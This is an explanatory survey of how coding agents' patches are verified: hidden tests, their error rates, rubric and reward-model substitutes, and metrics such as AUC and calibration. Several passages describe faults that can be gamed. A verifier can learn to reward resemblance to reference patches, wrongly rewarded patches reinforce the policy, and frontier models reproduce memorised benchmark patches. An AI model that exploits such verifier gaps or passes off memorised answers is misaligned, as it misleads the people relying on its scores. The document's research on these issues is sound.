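# Rubrics and learned reward models as substitutes for tests in verifying software-engineering agents

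## Coding agents, patches and the tests that judge them

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software repository. It searches files, runs commands, edits code and submits a patch, the set of code edits meant to resolve a request. Developers usually run tests to decide whether the patch is correct. But tests take work to set up, and much software has no useful ones, so researchers have built substitutes. A verifier is anything that scores a patch for correctness, including a test suite. An execution-free verifier scores a patch without running the repository's code or tests. When a verifier is a trained model, researchers call it a reward model, because its score can serve as the reward in training an agent.

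### One repair, from report to verdict

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the issue report and the fix for a small bug in Django, a web framework written in Python. Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The issue report pointed this out and proposed `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The fix that Django's maintainers accepted, known as the reference patch, changes one line in each of two classes in the same file.

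The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It then works in a loop, as Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Master*. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, the tool returns its output, and both are added to the history from which the model picks its next action. Their agent has three basic tools, one to run shell commands, one to view and edit files, and one to submit. On the Django bug, a competent agent would search for the validator classes, open the file, run a few lines of Python to confirm that the validators accept the line break, change both patterns, repeat the check and submit. The trajectory is the full record of messages, commands, tool outputs and edits, and it is much longer than the patch. The Django patch changes two lines, while most of the successful attempts that Song and colleagues collected took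 between 20 and 60 turns, and they kept trajectories of up to 80,000 tokens (word fragments) for training.

After the agent submits, a script extracts its edits with `git diff` and applies them to a clean copy of the repository. This happens inside a container, an isolated software environment, usually built with Docker, that holds the right version of every library the project needs. Then two groups of tests run, neither of which the agent has seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Here, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They would catch a patch that made the pattern so strict that it also rejected the @ sign.

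The rule for combining them is strict. Write U for the full set of tests, C′ for the patched code, and V(C′, u) = 1 if test u passes on it and 0 if it fails. Song and colleagues define the outcome as

Resolved = 1 if Σ V(C′, u) = |U|, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over every test in U. One failing test is enough to fail the patch, so an attempt that passes 49 tests out of 50 ends up level with one that does not even load. This outcome, pass or fail, is the test verdict, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch gets a pass. The verdict is only as good as the tests behind it, and OpenAI's reviewers found many that reject correct patches.

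### How well current agents do

Verifier studies mostly report resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of those tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. According to the difficulty bands in *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, 455 of the 500 tasks take an hour or less.

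Frontier agents now solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. Claude Opus 5 resolves 97.0 percent of them in the company's runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are within a percentage point of that, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Some of this success comes from memorization. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference patch or specific wording from the problem statement for certain tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

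The harder set, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, with reference patches that average 107 changed lines across four files. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale's own leaderboard at 61.5 percent, but Scale runs those tests itself and has not included the newest flagship models. Developers report higher scores when they run their own models on their own agent software. R&D World (2026) gives 80.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, citing Anthropic's system card, and Morph, a company that hosts models, lists 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro as well, because it estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable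 5.2* leaves out both sets and uses newer ones, including FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent.

Resolve rates are far lower in verifier studies because of the agents they use. Researchers who want to train an agent need a model whose weights they can change and that is small enough for them to train. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 9 billion parameters. Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolved fewer than 10 percent of the Verified tasks before training. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent called Mini-SE and deliberately gave it no way to run code.

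| Agent or model | Verified (%) | Pro, public tasks (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | – | Vals AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.0 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 89.9 | Morph |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.0 | 61.7 | Vals AI; Morph |
| Dockerless agent, 9B | 62.0 | 35.2 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SWE-Master, 32B | 61.4 | – | Song and colleagues |
| Mini-SE, 32B | 26.2 | – | Xu and colleagues |

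These runs used different agent software, so small gaps between them mean little. The large gaps are due at least as much to the model's age as to its size, since Qwen 3.8 27B is smaller than the two 32B models but well ahead of both.

Another reason to work with weaker agents is that they produce more failures. An agent that resolves 97 percent of 500 tasks leaves 15 failures, which is too few to tell a good verifier from a mediocre one. But these studies mostly cannot show whether a verifier that spots a weak agent's mistakes would also spot the rarer, and presumably subtler, mistakes of a strong agent.

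### What a verifier is for

One use of a verifier is to choose among finished patches. An agent's attempts differ from run to run, so a developer can sample K patches for the same issue, score them all and submit the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-K selection. Song and colleagues' agent resolves 61.4 percent of the Verified tasks with a single attempt. With eight attempts, and a language model that simulates test feedback instead of running the tests, it resolves 70.8 percent. At least one of the eight patches was right on 76.2 percent of tasks, which is the most any selection method could have achieved with those patches. The verifier therefore gained 9.4 of a possible 14.8 percentage points.

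Developers also use selection to clean training data. Zeng and colleagues had a pool of 16,000 good and bad trajectories. Their 9B model scored 59.6 percent on Verified before fine-tuning, 58.8 after fine-tuning on the whole pool, and 60.6 after fine-tuning on the 4,000 trajectories that their verifier scored highest. These differences are weak evidence, because one point on this benchmark is only five tasks. The difference is more convincing on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, where the filtered data gave 47.7 percent and the full pool 41.3.

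The other job is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy, meaning the agent model under training, attempts the same issue several times. The verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that its better attempts become more likely and its worse ones less so. "Better" is relative to the group. In the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues use, attempt i with reward r_i gets the weight

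A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the rewards are test verdicts and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the batch. The same happens if all eight pass.

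Pass/fail verdicts often don't distinguish between attempts at the same issue. Song and colleagues ran 3 to 12 attempts on each training issue and discarded most of the issues because the agent either always solved or always failed them. A verifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 could instead rank eight failed attempts by how close each came to solving the issue. However, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, magnifies small differences even when they are noise. If the verifier gives eight equally bad patches scores between 0.02 and 0.05 for no good reason, those differences affect the policy as much as real information would. Zeng and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging several independent scorings of each patch.

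A verifier's mistake also does more harm in training, because rewarding a wrong patch leads the policy to produce more patches like it, whereas picking the wrong patch out of eight for a developer affects only one task.

### Why not just run the tests?

Using tests to verify coding agents is hard to scale, mostly because every repository needs its own container. Setting one up, according to Zeng and colleagues, involves building the image, sorting out the dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing the scripts that run them and the code that reads the results. Automated pipelines exist, but they succeed on only a limited share of repositories. Xu and colleagues estimate that the work takes about seven minutes of human time per issue, even with a language model helping. Song and colleagues used about 13,000 images for training, spread over several machines, and at seven minutes each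 those would take some 1,500 hours to build. Artificial issues can reduce this work because many of them can share an image. SWE-smith, one of the datasets Song and colleagues drew on, gets 14,103 tasks out of 114 images this way. However, Xu and colleagues regard artificial issues as much less effective for training than real ones.

The containers that run tests can be unreliable. A training step with eight attempts at each of 64 issues needs 512 containers at once, and Xu and colleagues report that containers tend to crash under peak load. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably. Such failures can be mistaken for bad patches. Morph describes a July 2026 bug report about Scale's evaluation code, in which test suites that ran for more than 60 seconds could hit a default time limit. The program then wrote no result and counted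 the task as unresolved, with no visible error. A test run also takes minutes, while Xu and colleagues' verifier takes about a second per patch.

Zeng and colleagues point out that many private, corporate and old codebases can't be rebuilt reliably, let alone tested. It is unclear how often open-source issues lack tests. Xu and colleagues examined resolved issues in GitHub projects with more than 500 stars, but their paper gives 28.11 percent both as the share of issues that have tests and as the share that have none. Either way, more than a quarter of the issues have no tests.

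Training these verifiers still requires tests. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on patches from a set of 14,628 that they had labelled by running tests, and Zeng and colleagues needed test verdicts on patches for 3,700 issues. Once trained, the verifier can score patches in repositories that have no tests. The agent may perform worse without a working environment, however, because it cannot run the project's code while it works. In Zeng and colleagues' trials, frontier models scored between 3.0 and 13.9 points lower under this restriction.

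### Three families of substitute

Execution-free verifiers differ most in what they do when a new patch arrives.

A pass-or-fail classifier estimates the probability that a patch will pass the tests. Its developers collect patches, run the tests once to label them, and train a model on the results. At scoring time the model receives only the issue, the patch and often the trajectory. Zeng and colleagues object that this is too little information, since a model that never opens the repository cannot check whether the failing behaviour calls the function that the patch changed. Xu and colleagues object that a classifier trained on one agent's trajectories becomes tied to that agent's behaviour and does worse on another's.

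A rubric breaks the question into a weighted list of written criteria, and a judge, usually a general-purpose language model, decides whether the patch meets each one. For the Django bug, the list might require that both validators refuse a trailing line break, that ordinary usernames still work, and that the patch leaves unrelated files alone. Criteria like the last are hard to express as a test, which is why some developers now use rubrics alongside tests as well as in place of them. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that combines the two. Fable 5 solves 46.5 percent of the tasks on the basic measure, but 29.1 percent when task-specific rubrics and a judge of taste are added. GPT-5.5 falls from 56.8 to 15.9 percent, which reverses the two models' ranking. The rubrics and the judge clearly pick up something that the tests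 do not, but the scores don't show whether it is poor engineering or the judge's own preferences.

The remaining family gathers evidence before scoring a patch. Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues' verifier, first writes two to four questions based on the issue and the reference patch, such as where the fix should take effect or what else in the repository could break. It sends a separate sub-agent to investigate each question, with search tools that can read files but not change or run them, and then scores the patch using the answers. It was trained to do this on test verdicts, as a classifier is, so the families overlap in training even where they differ in use. Because it needs the reference patch, it can score an agent's attempts at a bug that somebody has already fixed, which suits training, but not a patch for a bug that is still open. Xu and colleagues' verifier uses neither the reference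 patch nor the repository. It reads up to four candidate patches for the same issue side by side and uses each as a check on the others.

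## What a passing test shows and what it misses

Developers train most of these verifiers on test verdicts and check nearly all of them against test verdicts, so any fault in the tests carries over into both training and evaluation. Whoever fixed the issue wrote the tests to check that one fix, but the benchmark uses them to grade every fix an agent writes. The tests can be too weak and pass wrong patches, or too narrow and reject correct patches that differ from the original fix in some detail the issue never mentioned.

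### A wrong patch that passes, a correct patch that fails

Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts, and its `PolyFit` class fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One SWE-bench task is to make `PolyFit` handle missing values. The hidden test uses data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that drops the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. The patch passes the test, but users still get an error when values are missing only from x. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the mistake by adding a test for that case.

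Tests can also reject correct code, as in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted Pylint's class diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The accepted fix put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that writes a working fix without a function of that name gets an import error before any check runs. OpenAI, which describes this case, also found tests that cover more than the task asks for. One fix in SymPy, an algebra library, resolved three issues, but the task description contains only one of them. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

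### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so the simplest check on a passing patch is to run more of the project's own tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every test file in the repositories on 877 passing patches by three leading agents of the time. Sixty-eight of the patches, or 7.8 percent, failed a test that the reference patch passes.

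Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write tests that pass on one of the two patches, the agent's or the reference, and fail on the other. This worked for 260 patches (29.6 percent). A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not judge the other 51 because the issue did not specify what should happen. In one of these, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to disk. The agent's patch fixed the crash but left one attribute of the figure empty after reloading, while the reference patch kept it available. Nothing in the issue favours either behaviour. From only the cases they were certain about, they estimate that 11 percent of passing patches are wrong. The true share is higher if any of the undecided patches are wrong too.

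*UTBoost* used a similar comparison, with GPT-4o writing the tests and two of the researchers reviewing each discrepancy. It found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. The researchers also found a bug in how SWE-bench reads test results from a text log. The bug garbled the names of tests whose output ran over two lines, and fixing it exposed 79 wrong passes.

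*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, searched more aggressively for weaknesses in the tests. It used GPT-5 to write incorrect versions of the reference patch that still passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests.

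Added tests can also be narrow. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests required details of the reference patch on 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests by hand. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Even without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the total. Some of these rejections are debatable. On one Django task, 25 patches fail because they do not convert the database password to text, which matters only if the password was set as a number. For agents up to the end of 2025, these studies seem to support an error rate of between a tenth and a fifth among passing patches.

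### How many failing patches are correct

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark even if all 362 unaudited tasks are sound. Tests were too narrow in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks and checked for unrequested behaviour in 18.8 percent. Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks in the benchmark at 5 to 10 percent, partly because maintainers had merged every fix. But a merge is evidence only that the reference patch works, not that the tests accept other working patches.

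To save engineers' time, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as reviewers. Each model reads the issue and the tests and assesses whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. The pair flags a task only if both models predict that some of these fixes would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, they flagged 89 percent of the narrow ones and 4 percent of the sound ones. They flagged 23 percent of Verified tasks and 35 percent of public Pro tasks. The Pro figure is less certain because there were no known-sound Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms.

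To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu gathered 2,186 patches that top submissions had produced for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken no pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests where they required more than the issue did. A loosened version counted only if the unfixed code still failed it and the reference patch and other previously passing patches still passed it. Of the failed patches, 61 percent passed the loosened tests.

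Any loosened test will let some wrong patches through, so they also made the model loosen the tests on 79 unflagged tasks. On those tasks, 29 percent of the failed patches then passed, most of them on five tasks. So at most 61 percent of the failed patches on the flagged tasks are correct. The difference between 61 and 29 percent is still large, and narrow tests are the obvious explanation for most of it.

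In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks broken, while a pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 27.4 percent broken. The two disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem on 9.4 percent of tasks and the pipeline on 4.1 percent. Weak tests may be harder for a model to detect because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad patch passes.

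METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a much lower estimate of wrongly failed patches. It asked maintainers to review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is tiny, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard, whether they would merge the code. The sample also included patches from fairly weak agents, which mostly fail because their patches are wrong. Strong agents' failures are concentrated on tasks with bad tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the top 30 submissions produced 2,434 failing patches on the 117 flagged tasks and only 812 on the 296 tasks that neither model flagged. A benchmark's failure labels can therefore be fairly reliable for a weak agent but poor for a strong one.

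### What maintainers would merge

METR mainly asked whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 Verified tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

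To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34 percent of tasks scores 50 percent. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Across models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

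These rejections are test errors only when the patch did not fix the issue or broke other code. Maintainers could also reject a patch because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The set-up also differs from ordinary work in ways that probably raised the rejection rate. One difference is that the agents could not revise a patch after comments, as a human contributor would. None of the models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

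The 68 percent matters as much as the gap when choosing what a verifier should predict, because maintainers judge qualities that tests miss but disagree with their own projects' past decisions on about a third of human patches. Some developers train on merged code, or on whether code survives later edits, and their training signal includes that noise along with the extra information. A rubric's rejection of a passing patch may likewise reflect a real defect or a matter of taste.

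### What a model learns from faulty verdicts

A model can learn a good deal from labels that are often wrong. Suppose the tests pass a share α of wrong patches and fail a share β of correct ones. If a patch has probability p of being correct, then

P(pass) = α(1 − p) + (1 − β)p = α + (1 − α − β)p.

A pass-or-fail classifier learns to estimate this quantity. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a patch that is 90 percent likely to be correct scores 0.83, and one that is 30 percent likely to be correct scores 0.41. The scores range only from 0.2 to 0.9, but patches that are more likely to be correct still score higher as long as α + β is less than 1. With enough examples, individual wrong labels average out.

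However, this only works if α and β are the same for every kind of patch, and they aren't. Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, and found that 35 handled the main case but missed others. If the training tests regularly fail to catch that mistake, α is high for patches that make it, so the classifier learns to give them high scores, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident.

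Narrow tests have a similar effect. A patch that happens to use the reference patch's names passes more often than an equally good one that doesn't, so a verifier that has seen the reference patch can learn to reward resemblance to it. Agents sometimes get such details from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

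Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SWE-RM* that tests taken from repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, but they still label their training trajectories with fail-to-pass tests. If those are the only tests that count, a patch that fixes the bug and breaks something else gets a positive label. Increasing the training data from 500 examples to 100,000 cut the calibration error, the average gap between the verifier's scores and the share of patches that pass, from 0.481 to about a seventh of that. But because this error is measured against test results, it would also fall if the verifier became better at predicting the tests' mistakes.

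Beyond some point, then, agreeing more with the tests makes a verifier worse. Let q be the share of patches that pass, a the share of passing patches that are wrong, and b the share of failing patches that are correct. A perfect judge of correctness would agree with the tests on a share

1 − qa − (1 − q)b

of the patches. Take a set in which half the patches pass. With a = 0.11, Wang and colleagues' estimate, and b = 0.04, roughly what METR's small sample suggests, the perfect judge agrees with the tests 92.5 percent of the time. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, which is plausible for strong agents given Aggarwal and Hu's results, it agrees only 75 percent of the time. A verifier that scored 85 percent on that second set would have to be reproducing some of the tests' errors.

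Xu and colleagues' verifier agrees with the tests on 72.2 percent of patches, in a set where about half pass and some come from models as old as GPT-4o. It can probably still improve by this measure. They argue that the noise in its judgments is worth accepting because a verifier makes much more data usable, and the agent they trained with it did improve. But they trained that agent on an existing dataset of well-tested issues, so they have not yet shown that adding untested issues would help enough to make up for the noise.

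### Dropping the tasks that nobody solves

A common way to clean training data, used by Song and colleagues, is to run an agent several times on each task and drop the tasks it never passes. A task that no agent solves may well have narrow tests or a broken environment, and this is a good guess when the agents are strong. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 85 percent of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5 percent of the tasks that at least 90 percent of those submissions solved.

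With a weaker agent, the same filter discards many sound but difficult tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability s on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^k. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a 66 percent chance of failing eight times in a row, in which case the filter discards the task. This leaves the verifier with few examples of correct solutions to hard problems, which it would need to grade a stronger agent later.

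The filter also leaves many bad tests in place. Weak tests get through easily because wrong patches pass them. Narrow tests often get through too, since on average 31 percent of the top submissions solve a flagged task, whether by following the project's conventions, by luck or from memory. If only one of eight attempts passes, the task is kept and the other seven enter the training data as failures, even if some are correct.

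Auditing the tests directly avoids some of this. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well generated tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, used a language model to read each task's issue, reference patch and tests together, and excluded tasks whose tests were weak or tied to one implementation. A second filter removed tasks that were too easy, leaving 619 of the original 1,144. Repairing the tests keeps more of the data. Aggarwal and Hu obtained a usable looser version for 93 of the 108 flagged tasks they tried, but some repairs introduce new errors. In one Pylint task, the correct output is the path to the program, but the repaired test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

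All of these methods need tests to start from, and most real fixes come without any. Xu and colleagues collected 610,804 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 11,854 popular Python projects. After they removed those with unsuitable descriptions or sprawling patches, roughly 365,000 remained. According to the paper's appendix, 102,494 of these, or 28.11 percent, also changed the project's tests. A project's older tests may still cover some of the other 72 percent, but they rarely show whether the bug is gone. A verifier would be most useful for these fixes, but its developers have no test verdicts to check it against.

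## Measuring how well a verifier predicts test results

Researchers mostly report three measures of how well a verifier predicts test verdicts: best-of-K selection, AUC and calibration error. The same verifier can score well on one and poorly on another, partly because best-of-K selection compares patches for a single task, while researchers usually compute the other two over patches for hundreds of tasks at once.

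### Choosing the best of K patches

The result of best-of-K selection is the share of tasks on which the highest-scoring patch passes. It needs two reference points. Random choice gives the agent's ordinary resolve rate. A perfect selector submits a passing patch whenever there is one. If c of the n patches collected for a task pass, a random choice passes with probability c/n. A perfect selector with K of those patches to choose from succeeds with probability

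1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to pick K patches out of n. Averaging each quantity over the tasks gives the floor and the ceiling, and a verifier's result can then be stated as a share of the possible gain:

(best-of-K − random) / (perfect − random).

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares using rubrics to select one of 16 patches per task with random choice and a perfect selector. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, random choice resolves 39.6 percent of the Verified tasks, the rubrics 54.2 percent and a perfect selector 65.6 percent, so the rubrics achieve 56 percent of the possible gain over random choice. With patches from the weaker Qwen3-32B, the figures are 22.6, 40.6 and 51.4 percent, and the rubrics achieve 62.5 percent of the possible gain.

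A verifier has less room to improve on random choice when the agents are stronger. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) chose among three patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Random choice would resolve 76.1 percent of tasks and a perfect selector would resolve 84.4 percent, while the verifier resolved 78.2 percent. Random choice is too easy a baseline when the patches come from different models, because a developer could always submit the best model's patch. That would have resolved 76.8 percent of these tasks.

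Some studies count only the tasks where selection can make a difference. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Only 148 of the 500 tasks had both a passing and a failing attempt. On those tasks, choosing an attempt at random succeeds 57.9 percent of the time, and choosing with the paper's best verifier succeeds 73.8 percent of the time. The gain of 15.9 points amounts to about 24 tasks, or 4.7 points on the whole benchmark. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who compares the gain on the 148 tasks with another study's gain on all 500 will overrate it by a factor of about three.

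### Ranking and calibration

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. For P passing patches with scores s_i and N failing patches with scores t_j,

AUC = (1 / PN) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1(s_i > t_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = t_j) ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

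Suppose two patches for a task pass, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three fail, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first passing patch scores higher than all three failing ones and the second scores higher than two, so AUC is 5/6. If the verifier had given the second passing patch 0.1, AUC would fall to 3/6. Best-of-K selection would not change, because the patch with 0.9 has the highest score either way.

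A verifier with a high AUC can still choose a wrong patch when it picks from many samples. For example, a verifier that ranks every passing patch above every failing one, except that it gives the top score to 1 percent of failing patches, has an AUC of 0.99. If a developer samples 32 patches for a task and 16 of them fail, the chance that at least one of the 16 gets the top score is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15 percent, and the verifier then picks a wrong patch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this result: as the number of sampled patches, K, grows, the success rate approaches the fraction of patches at the very top of the score range that pass, regardless of how well the verifier ranks the rest.

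Verifiers with similar AUCs can differ widely in how well they choose among attempts. On trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Shum and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.776 for an older verifier from the SWE-Gym project and 0.783 for their own. With 32 attempts to choose from, the older verifier resolved 51.2 percent of tasks and theirs resolved 62.0 percent. A single attempt resolves 51.6 percent, so the older verifier was no better than random choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained three verifiers that all have an AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench but succeed on 45.6, 63.6 and 73.8 percent of the mixed tasks. The lowest figure is 12 points worse than random choice.

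AUC also puts judges that answer only yes or no at a disadvantage, because they produce many ties. For such a judge, AUC is the average of the share of passing patches it accepts and the share of failing patches it rejects. Zeng and colleagues compared Dockerless, which gives a graded score, with general-purpose models that returned only 0 or 1. Dockerless scored 0.810, and GPT-5.4, the best of the others, scored 0.759. Some of that lead may come from the finer scale, since GPT-5.4 might have scored higher if it had also given probabilities.

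Calibration error (ECE) concerns whether the scores work as probabilities. The researcher sorts n patches into bins by score, usually ten, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its patches that pass:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | pass rate in bin m − average score in bin m |.

Suppose a verifier scores 50 patches at 0.9, of which 30 pass the tests, and another 50 at 0.2, of which 10 pass. The pass rate in the first bin is 0.6, which is 0.3 below the score. In the second bin it is 0.2, which matches the score. Each bin holds half the patches, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by bin size, is 0.15.

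A verifier can have a low ECE and still fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. If 30 percent of patches pass, a verifier that scores every patch 0.3 has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Poor calibration also need not hurt selection, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Two of Shum and colleagues' trial verifiers had calibration errors of 0.121 and 0.541 on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, yet using them to choose among 32 trajectories resolved 71.0 and 70.6 percent of tasks, respectively.

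### What happens when tasks are pooled

A verifier can have an excellent AUC and ECE without being able to distinguish between patches for the same task. Suppose 9 of 10 patches pass on an easy task and 1 of 10 passes on a hard one, and the verifier scores every patch for the easy task 0.9 and every patch for the hard task 0.1. The 10 passing and 10 failing patches form 100 pairs. The passing patch scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the failing patch scores higher in 1, so AUC is 0.90, with ties counted as half. ECE is 0 because 90 percent of the patches scored 0.9 pass, as do 10 percent of those scored 0.1. But all ten patches for each task have the same score, so using the verifier to choose among them is the same as choosing at random.

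Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found exactly this pattern in two Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which one agent solved nine times and once in ten attempts. They split the pooled figure into two parts:

AUC_pooled = w · AUC_within + (1 − w) · AUC_between.

The weight w is the share of passing–failing pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. AUC_within covers only those pairs, and AUC_between covers the rest. In the two-task example w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. If every task has the same number of attempts, w cannot exceed one divided by the number of tasks, so on a 500-task benchmark at least 99.8 percent of the comparisons are between different tasks, however many attempts each task has. With one attempt per task w is zero, as Bulut (2026) points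 out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and the pooled AUC does not measure how well the verifier tells apart attempts at the same task.

Task difficulty alone can produce a very high AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each of 80,036 trajectories from three Llama models using only the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task, and reached a pooled AUC of 0.945. When attempts from several agents are pooled, differences between agents can also raise the AUC, because stronger agents pass more often. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that treated all tasks as equally difficult still had an AUC of 0.715 from these differences.

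Pooled AUC overstates a predictor's performance by widely varying amounts. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from a model's internal states whether it will solve a mathematics problem, and got an AUC of 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems, which is chance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), also on reasoning models, reports 0.799 pooled and 0.583 within questions for one measure of a model's confidence. For coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a published predictor that follows the agent's behaviour. Its pooled AUC reached 0.77, but its within-task AUC stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run.

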